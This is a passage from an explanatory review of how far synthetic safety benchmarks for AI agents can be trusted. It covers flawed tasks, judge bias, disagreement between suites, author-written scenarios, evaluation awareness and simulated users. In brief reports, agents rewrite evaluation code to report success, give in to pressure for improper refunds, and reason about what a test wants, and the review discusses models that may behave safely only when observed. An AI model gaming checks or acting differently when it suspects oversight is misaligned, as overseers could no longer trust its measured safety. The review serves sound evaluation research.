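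When Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. (A model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts.) Those averages imply that the models scored under 2% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails will always raise the average, so the rise alone is little evidence that the tasks were flawed. The main evidence is the specific faults that Kirgis and colleagues found in each task.

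τ-Bench mainly measures capability, and there a broken task makes an agent look worse. In a safety suite a similar fault would often make the agent look better. If the vendor forgot to put the payroll file in the test folder, no agent could leak it, and the scorer would record a pass.

Even when overall scores are correct, agents with similar scores can also differ in ways that matter for safety. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated passenger presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the benchmark, but on these tasks GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Kirgis and colleagues also collected cases from other evaluators' reports that final scores had concealed or distorted, including agents that rewrote the evaluation code to report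 success and agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

AI judges can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues list several known biases, including inflating the scores of long answers by about 15% and favoring a model's own output by 5 to 7%. In one of their comparisons, GPT-5.4 was both the judge and a candidate, which they acknowledge could have affected its score. Scoring can also miss violations when it covers only part of what the agents do. In AgentLeak, a suite that tests privacy in multi-agent systems, an auditor who checked only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

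### What the suites leave out

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 suites that test agents' behaviour, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Thirty-four run in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with real or imitation tools. Four run real tools in software containers, one uses live systems, and one uses a language model to generate the tools' responses. Twenty-six of the 40 give the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools. None is designed mainly to test whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request, and Li and colleagues report that nobody has checked the suites' results against real incidents.

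Most of the suites, twenty-four in all, also score safety without usefulness, so an agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe. Another twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one tests directly for needless refusals. Combined scores can be much lower than ordinary completion rates. One suite of web tasks counts a task as complete only if the agent also followed the policy, and on average agents scored less than two thirds of their ordinary completion rate.

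Li and colleagues also argue that a suite's realism biases its results, with more unsafe behaviour appearing in more realistic suites. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86% of risky tasks even when the user's request was harmless. ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools, reported a failure rate of 23.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to agents that appear safe because they are incompetent, and they warn that less realistic suites could come to overstate safety dangerously as agents improve.

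The comparison does not isolate the effect of fidelity, because the two suites also differ in their tasks, models and scorers. The 23.9% is for the safest agent in the ToolEmu study, so it is a poor match for a range of 50 to 86%. Li and colleagues borrow the phrase "security by incompetence" for their explanation from WASP, the one suite they class as live. Incompetence can evidently make agents look safer than they are in realistic settings too, perhaps more so if those settings are harder to work in. A fair test would run the same agents on the same tasks and change only the environment.

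AI safety benchmarks in general have these gaps too. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 AI safety benchmarks by how well the designers already understood the risks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, and only two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Thirty-six of the 210 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

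Even for a known risk, a benchmark rate doesn't reflect how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that are of that kind. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm prompts make up 0.05% and sexual content 5.93%. The formula gives about one unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, so the latter is about 800 times as frequent even though the two refusal rates look fairly similar. (Yu and colleagues print 0.12% for sexual content, but their own inputs give 0.9%.) The method assumes that real prompts are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and it leaves out severity, which might well be greater for self-harm.

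In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gaps in three agent suites directly. They took four environments from each suite, such as email, travel and online shopping, and audited them in three steps.

1. A language model turned each of the suite's unsafe cases into a short rule stating what the agent must or must not do. The researchers kept a small set of rules that together made the suite's own cases safe.
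2. Another model generated 500 new cases for each environment. It first listed chains of tool calls that could go wrong, then supplied users and situations to go with them.
3. The researchers added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removed each new case once the agent handled it safely. They counted whatever remained unsafe at the end as uncovered by the suite.

Chen and colleagues summarise the uncovered share as more than 20%. That is roughly right as an average, but the share ranges from 5.6% to 78.0% across the 36 combinations of environment and model in their main experiment, and is below 20% in 17 of them. It also depends on the judge. In the email environment, it was 56.4% with one AI judge and 45.8% with another.

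The measure counts a case as uncovered if it remains unsafe, whether because no rule covers it or because the agent ignored a rule that does. In the email, health, travel and social media environments of one suite, GPT-4o-mini left between 51.8 and 69.6% of cases uncovered, and GPT-5 left between 7.6 and 13.4%. The suite was the same for both, so much of the difference must lie in how well the two models apply the rules. Chen and colleagues also compared the uncovered cases with the originals, and in most environments more than half showed a pattern that the suite lacked. Their figures are therefore good evidence that an agent can pass one of these suites without being tested on some unsafe situations. The figures can't be used to estimate how often such situations occur in an office, because a model generated the cases to find failures.

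### Why suites can disagree and still be valid

Consulting several suites may not make up for the weaknesses of any one, because suites can rank the same models very differently. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four suites. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents follow hostile instructions planted in the material they read. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to reach a performance target. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm but among the least safe on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

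Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Li and colleagues obtained 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the suites agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The p-value of 0.94 means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

That result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that suite could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo scores are also puzzling, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed practically every planted instruction there and none on InjecAgent, which tests for the same weakness. Li and colleagues reply that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and that the scores were consistent across AgentDojo's workplaces.

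Scores recorded the wrong way round would be just as consistent. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in the published table, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19 as printed and about 0.56 with the AgentDojo column reversed. A W of 0.56 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.01), though much of it comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe model on all four suites. The reversal is only a conjecture, but checking a few of the logs could settle it.

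Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence of disagreement, because their main comparison does not use AgentDojo. They ran 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm and again found different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89 out of 1, but it resisted only 32% of the attacks on InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless logs as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything.

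The same study shows how unreliable small comparisons can be. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off in which models that were better at clearing harmless logs on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm. The rank correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model figure is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

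Suites can disagree in this way and still be valid, because they may measure different abilities. Refusing a user's harmful request is a different ability from ignoring an instruction hidden in a web page, and an agent can have one without the other. One suite's score therefore can't be used as a measure of safety in general. A vendor whose agent did well on AgentHarm, for example, has no grounds for claiming that it resists hidden instructions.

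Comparing a suite with another test of the same thing is a more useful check of its validity. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate. Across 19 models, the correlation was +0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge, with a wide interval of +0.17 to +0.97. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with a test of whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios was only +0.13. AgentHarm seems to measure harmful compliance reasonably well but to provide little information about other kinds of misconduct.

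AgentDojo and InjecAgent could be compared in the same way, since both test whether agents follow hidden instructions. If they ranked models differently, that would cast doubt on at least one of them. Wang and colleagues could run only five models on AgentDojo, too few to tell whether the rankings differ, and the row of zeros on InjecAgent spoils the comparison in Li and colleagues' data.

### Who wrote the scenarios

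A suite's author can also affect the score, especially if the same person built the control it tests. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested a gate for coding agents as part of a proposal called Runtime Assurance Contracts. The gate lets an agent change a file only if every mandatory check passes. Zabolotnii built the gate and also wrote the first test cases.

An early version of the study had 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near copies of one another, the same problem as in the vendor's ten variants of each template. Zabolotnii rebuilt the set with 174 distinct cases, 87 with a deliberate fault and 87 harmless counterparts. On the first run, the gate let through seven of the 87 faults. Zabolotnii then replaced the gate's case-specific rules with general ones, and on the second run it let none through. It wrongly refused two of the 87 harmless cases.

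As an outside check, Zabolotnii had an AI model from another company write a second set of test cases. The model received the declared policy and a public description of the gate's checks, but not the gate itself, the earlier cases or any results. It produced 79 faults and 45 harmless cases, and Zabolotnii froze the set before running it. The gate let through 35 of the 79 faults. Zabolotnii reviewed all 35, judged 17 to be outside the gate's scope, and traced two more to a defect in the test set-up. That left 16 missed faults out of 62 in scope, or 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 38%.

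| Test set | Faults let through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Author's set, first run | 7 of 87 | 8% |
| Author's set, after changes to the gate | 0 of 87 | 0% |
| Independent set, all faults | 35 of 79 | 44% |
| Independent set, within the gate's remit | 16 of 62 | 26% |

*How Zabolotnii's gate performed on its author's scenarios and on independent ones*

If the 87 faults in the author's set had been independent random draws, a clean run would have put an upper limit of about 3.4% on the failure rate. The rate on the independent set was more than seven times that limit. The gate's author chose the exclusions, so a reader who distrusts them can use the 44% figure instead. Neither rate from the independent set predicts the failure rate in use, because that set is also invented and contains one example of each kind of fault, regardless of how common that kind is.

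Changing how the gate combined its checks would not have helped. Zabolotnii also tried a rule that adds up weighted risk scores, tuned in hindsight to perform as well as possible, and it let through exactly the same 35 faults. Both rules relied on the same detectors, so neither could catch a fault that every detector missed.

A suite can also be only partly independent of the software it tests. In another part of the study, a separate AI session wrote 24 scenarios about merging code, containing 72 proposed actions, without seeing the software under test. Two AI judges then labelled the actions according to a written policy. Zabolotnii's system matched all 72 labels, but so did a rival system that followed the same policy. Because the developer, the rival and the judges had all worked from that policy, the test could show whether the software followed it but not whether the policy was right.

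*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) shows how a separate test set can lose its independence after it has been written. The paper describes another safety control for agents, a system of 170 rules that inspects each tool call before it runs. On 300 scenarios that guided its development, the system gave the correct verdict 95.0% of the time. Adding four optional rules that recognise the made-up web addresses in some of those scenarios raised the figure to 97.0%. This is the DARPA problem on a small scale, since real attackers need not use those addresses. Yang leaves the four rules out of the production system and the headline score.

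Yang also built a second set of 630 scenarios after freezing a version of the rules. When one of these exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The system then scored 96.7% on the 630, slightly higher than on the scenarios used to develop it. Like the vendor's weekly repairs to its gate, these patches make the final score a weaker predictor of later performance, and Yang acknowledges that the score does not show how the system handles unseen cases. Zabolotnii's 16 of 62, by contrast, comes from a first run on unseen cases.

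Even with the patches, AgentTrust's rules failed to stop 6.4% of the dangerous actions in the second set, about 22 of 344. One person, Yang, wrote the rules and both sets of scenarios. Yang has published all the scenarios with their labels and invites outsiders to write their own.

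## Experiments on whether the test is recognised

The last of the vendor's five links is that the agent behaves in an office as it did in the test, and even outside authors and a flawless scorer would not establish this. Experimenters can examine part of that link by giving the same subjects the same task twice and changing only whether they know it is a test. Researchers have done roughly this with pilots and clinicians for years. It is harder with AI models, because an experimenter can tell a pilot what to expect but cannot easily find out whether a model has worked out that it is being tested.

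### Pilots who know what is coming

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots through a stall (in which the wings lose lift), wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, the measures included reaction times, altitude lost, errors and the share of successful recoveries. The pilots reacted more slowly and carried out the correct procedure less well when an emergency came as a surprise.

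Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether their participants were surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) included such a check in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Their 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator and repeated the last one until they got it right. Each pilot then met the same stall in two versions, and the experimenters varied which came first. In both, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose upwards.

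In one version, the pilots knew the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, the experimenters told them that a new part of the study, on spatial disorientation, had begun. The stall then started while the pilot was looking away from the instruments to answer a question about motion sickness. Pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one. The experimenters scored each recovery on four criteria based on the procedure the US aviation regulator recommends.

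| Criterion | Stall expected | Stall by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Begins by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Responds to stall warnings in time and avoids further ones | 10 | 5 |
| Uses the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

*Number of pilots, out of 20, who met each criterion*

Every pilot met at least as many of the criteria when expecting the stall as when surprised by it. Distraction may explain some of the difference, because the pilots were looking away from the instruments when the unexpected stall began. They took 2.0 seconds on average to react when they expected the stall and 4.1 seconds when they didn't. By then a wing might already have begun to drop, and a pilot who levelled it at the same time as pushing the nose down failed the second criterion.

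All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered both times, and none came near a critical safety limit. An examiner who recorded only whether the aircraft recovered would therefore have seen no effect of surprise. Most agent suites score only pass or fail, which could hide a difference in the same way.

The pilots also knew throughout that they were in a simulator, and they reported similar anxiety in the two conditions. Landman and colleagues point out that real danger could make the effect larger. The effect could also shrink with more practice, since several pilots had trouble even with the stall they expected. The researchers recommend training that includes surprise and favour varied scenarios over predictable ones.

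The reasons why pilots do worse may not apply to agents. A surprised pilot has to replace one understanding of the situation with another, and being startled makes this harder. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more strongly startled also processed information more slowly. Such a pilot is trying to follow the procedure and failing, whereas the main worry with an agent is that it can follow the procedure but won't when it sees no sign of a test. Clinicians are a closer comparison.

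### What doctors know and what they do

Health researchers send actors, known as standardised patients, to clinics with a rehearsed complaint. The doctor treats the actor as an ordinary patient. Some weeks later, the researchers return and openly present the same case to the same doctor as a hypothetical. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes the second visit, in which one member of the survey team plays the patient and the team records what the doctor would do. In the tuberculosis version, the patient has had a cough and fever for two to three weeks. The doctor handles the case correctly by ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or by referring the patient elsewhere.

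In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81% of the hypothetical cases correctly but only about 36% of the actors' visits, a difference of 45 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37 to 53). *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports a gap of 47 points in China and 62 points in Delhi for X-rays and sputum tests alone. In both places the doctors also gave the actors more unnecessary medicine than they said they would. Researchers call this difference the know-do gap and have found similar results for childhood illnesses in India.

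Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the same doctors gave the right answers when asked. Recognising a test may not explain all of it either. In a hypothetical case, nobody pays for the X-ray, no other patients are waiting, and no patient is hoping to be given pills. The 45-point gap therefore combines the effect of being assessed with the effect of facing no consequences.

An office suite usually has the same two features. The vendor's agent can refuse a simulated colleague with little consequence, because nobody misses a deadline or complains to the manager. If the vendor tunes the agent or the gate after customers complain about refusals, the system in service may be more permissive than the one tested.

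Studies of hand washing in hospitals come closer to isolating the observer's effect, because staff do the same work whether or not they are watched. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* covers an intensive care unit in São Paulo where two rooms had electronic counters. When both human observers and counters were monitoring, the observers recorded hand hygiene on 64.7% of the occasions that called for it, and the counters recorded 70.6%. With no observer present, the counters recorded 40.3% across more than 26,000 occasions.

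The counters did not give lower figures than the human observers in that comparison, so switching to them can't explain the fall of about 30 points. However, the counters ran around the clock, so differences between shifts could explain part of it. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites comparisons of open and secret observation at other hospitals, in which the difference ranged from 7 to 34 points. An auditor therefore cannot use these studies to set a standard discount for an agent's score.

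### Whether models can tell

A model can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in several ways that are easy to confuse. They may ask a model whether a conversation was a test, count how often it raises the possibility unprompted, or compare how it behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A safety certificate depends on the model's behaviour, which is harder to study than its answers or unprompted remarks about being tested.

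Models' ability to tell tests from real use is now well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 logs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each log, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model to maximise its performance, and scored each log by the share of answers that indicated a test.

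The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test log gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did better than the older ones.

Some of this comes from differences in format and writing style rather than recognition of a test. About 76% of the test logs are chats, against 56% of the real logs, so a model that called every chat a test and every agent log real would score about 0.60 from that difference alone. In a separate experiment on real conversations, the identity of the model that had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. An auditor who takes real logs from one model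 and test logs from another may therefore partly measure whether a judge can tell the two models apart.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one otherwise. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to find out how models recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Another language model played the user and made up the tools' output. The standard version of this set-up often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output, so the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code,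 a widely used coding agent.

They also had logs of their own colleagues' real work with Claude Code. A language model summarised the job in each log, and the researchers ran the same jobs in the simulation to produce a matching set of logs. When given one real and one simulated log, two of the three Claude models they tried picked out the simulated one less than half the time. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

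The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, even though they ran in the same simulation. In their reasoning, the models often wrote that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real logs. Making the simulated environment more realistic had largely stopped it from revealing the test, but what happened in the scenarios still did.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test. If the agent meets the same tasks in real use, it should be equally suspicious there, so the test would still represent its behaviour. This argument works for some of the vendor's scenarios, because real offices do get emails from strangers asking for the payroll file, and an agent might suspect that any of them is a test. It works less well for temptations that hardly ever arise outside tests. It is useful to compare how often the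 same model suspects a test in real traffic and in evaluations, as OpenAI has done.

### Awareness that models do not mention

Many developers measure awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the institute's scenarios, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Such a remark does not mean the model acted on it, and the models often mentioned a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

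The simulation can also hide an agent's awareness that it is being tested. The model running the test could rewind the conversation and try again, and often did so after the agent voiced suspicion. An auditor who reads only the final versions will therefore miss some of these remarks. Souly and colleagues also report averages over all versions.

A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is not good evidence that it recognises fewer tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of tests that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

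Researchers have therefore looked for awareness of testing inside the models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of six open models on 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair they told the model that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activity between the two gave them a direction, and they measured how far each model's activity on other prompts lay along it. At each model's best layer, this measure separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

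A judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 benchmark questions. The internal measure was a poor predictor of which answers would contain such a sign, with correlations below 0.19.

That weak link is not very surprising, because all 1,000 questions came from a single benchmark. The internal measure therefore had no real messages to separate from tests, and there were few remarks to predict. Heidari and colleagues also used a technique called steering to push the internal activity of four of the models towards the "evaluation" side. Signs of awareness in those models' output then rose by up to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. This shows that the direction affects what models say about testing, but the experiment did not measure whether it affects how safely they behave.

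If a model does not mention being tested, researchers studying hidden awareness do not know whether it has recognised the test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to signal when it believes it is being tested. They used about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI systems that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training taught the model to keep the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

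| Type of prompt | Told nothing about the setting | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

*Share of answers in which the trained model added the section sign*

The researchers then tested whether three kinds of method for reading the model's internal activity could predict the sign before it appeared. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and none worked on all four. An auditor could not rely on any of them to decide whether the agent in a particular clean run knew it was being tested.

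The section sign is an imperfect guide to awareness, though, because it appears mostly on questions that look like exam questions. On AgentHarm, one of the agent suites, the model never added it when told nothing about the setting, and added it only 6.3% of the time when told outright that it was in an evaluation. Its training used ordinary benchmark prompts, which were too different from tool use. The experiment therefore shows that existing methods are poor at detecting a simple kind of hidden awareness, but it reveals little about agents, whose cues are probably subtler.

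### How far awareness changes behaviour

The pilots and doctors did better when they knew they were being tested. The evidence for AI models is more mixed, and some of the best-known comparisons cannot show whether recognising the test caused the change in behaviour.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, examined both how often models suspected a test and whether they acted more safely when they did. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected an evaluation in 19% of hazardous tasks that consisted of a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model saw the results of its actions and continued. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. The two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they voiced suspicion.

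If suspicion caused that whole difference, its effect on a suite's score would depend on how often it occurred. The measured rate of unsafe actions would be 39% for a model that never suspected a test, about 36% for one that suspected a test in 19% of episodes, and 24% for one that recognised every test. The problem would therefore grow as models got better at recognising tests, and the newest models in *EvalDetectBench* were the best at it.

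But suspicion may not be the cause. A blatantly dangerous request is more likely both to look like a test and to make a model refuse, which alone could produce the difference. *SayDo* reports that awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. A model that recognises a test can also guess wrongly what the tester wants. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right response might be to refuse, but then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

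Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence, and Donnelly and colleagues review several. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering models towards or away from this awareness changed their safety-related behaviour, although the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing remarks about evaluation in models' reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions. However, the review also cites a finding that adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

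These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in method and task. Deleting a remark from a model's reasoning does not necessarily remove the recognition behind it, so a small effect could mean either that awareness matters little or that the experiment left most of it in place. Steering acts on the model's internal activations, but not every change that follows comes from a change in awareness. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B too strongly, it began to return empty answers. The task also matters, since recognising a test is more likely to affect a model's behaviour when it is deciding whether to hide something than when it is answering a factual question.

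The institute's case study cannot settle the matter either. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so sabotage did not differ between runs in which a model suspected a test and runs in which it did not. They acknowledge that a model inclined to sabotage might hold back unless it was confident of not being caught. Such a model would also have shown no sabotage in this study.

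On present evidence, an auditor should assume that a capable agent can often recognise that a suite of synthetic scenarios is a test. Whether it then behaves differently seems to depend on the model and the task. A clean result is the weakest evidence of safety where the agent has something to gain by behaving well only when observed. Nobody yet knows how much to discount such a result.

### The gate and the agent behind it

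For the vendor's certificate, it matters which part of the system could recognise the test. A gate made of fixed rules cannot recognise it, so it gives an oversized payment the same verdict in a simulated office as in a real one. Whoever wrote the rules may have fitted them to the test, as with the rules for made-up web addresses that Yang left out of AgentTrust, but an auditor can find this by reading the rules.

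The agent behind the gate can recognise the test, and it determines what reaches the gate. Suppose it declined 48 of the vendor's 60 requests because they looked like a test, but would decline only 30 of the same requests from real colleagues. Then 12 unsafe attempts would reach the gate in the test and 30 in the office. If the gate misses one unsafe attempt in 20, the expected number that get through rises from 0.6 to 1.5, although the gate is the same. The rise would be larger if the unsuspecting agent also tried actions that the rules did not cover.

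An auditor can prevent evaluation awareness from distorting a test of the gate by leaving the agent out and sending unsafe calls to the gate directly. This test would measure how many of those calls the gate stops, but not how often unsafe actions occur in an office, because that also depends on how often the agent attempts them.

Gates that use a language model to judge each call lack this advantage. Such a gate reads the names, amounts and messages in a call, which could reveal a test to it as they could to an agent. Souly, Li, Heidari, Donnelly and their colleagues experimented on models that were doing tasks, answering questions or reading logs, but none of them tested whether a model acting as a gate becomes stricter when it suspects a test.

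## Experiments that replace real users, tools and time

A synthetic suite replaces real users, software and time with stand-ins, so an agent may behave differently in real use even if it never suspects it is being tested. Each stand-in can raise or lower a safety score. Experimenters measure the effect by changing one stand-in while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. Most of these experiments compare one simulation with another, and hardly any compare a simulation with a real deployment. Many also count finished tasks rather than unsafe actions, so applying their results to safety requires further argument.

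### Simulated users

Two studies replaced the simulated customer in τ-Bench with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people recruited online played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Software checked the final state of the database to determine whether the agent had succeeded.

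The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only ask for help with a return. The simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to accuse the agent of anything. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

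By contrast, the agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, interprets a similar result differently. Naous and colleagues trained models on real users' messages, and assistants performed worse with these simulated users. The survey treats this drop as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Either explanation could be right in a given case, so a lower agent score does not by itself show that a simulated user is more realistic.

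As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on the quality of the interaction, especially on seeming human, but slightly lower on completing the task. The automatic check of the database also agreed poorly with people, who judged 71% of the conversations it failed to be successes and 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Faulty tasks may explain some of this disagreement, since Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the airline set. Customers' opinions are not a good measure of safety either, because a customer who gets a refund against company policy has reason to call the conversation a success.

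In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by more than three points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five runs with a simulated customer. It succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had passed three of five simulated runs. Simulation therefore seemed to underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones.

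Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so some of the "hardest" tasks probably just had unlucky runs and would have looked easier on any repeat, with a person or a model. The selection also fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%, only about five points above the 45.2% for Americans.

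The differences between groups of people do not depend on that sorting. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. A suite that simulates only one kind of user would miss these gaps.

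Neither study counted unsafe actions, but Seshadri and colleagues did record cases where the agent took the right action with the wrong details, an error that can clearly be unsafe. An office agent might, for example, send the payroll file to the wrong Sam. If a simulated colleague always gives full names, the agent has no chance to make that mistake and looks safer. Clear instructions can also raise measured harm, because an agent may get further with harmful requests from a simulated user it always understands than with those from a real, muddled wrongdoer. Simulated users therefore probably make agents look too safe in tests for accidents, but the direction of the bias is unknown for deliberate misuse.

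### Simulated patients

In a medical experiment, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes closer to safety. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, they gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each.

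The researchers also gave the cases directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient advised by the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real person advised by the model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

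*Results in the medical experiment, averaged over the three models for the first two rows*

People who consulted a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. This may be partly because people left out information the model needed, as they did in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of all conversations or more, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. When two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

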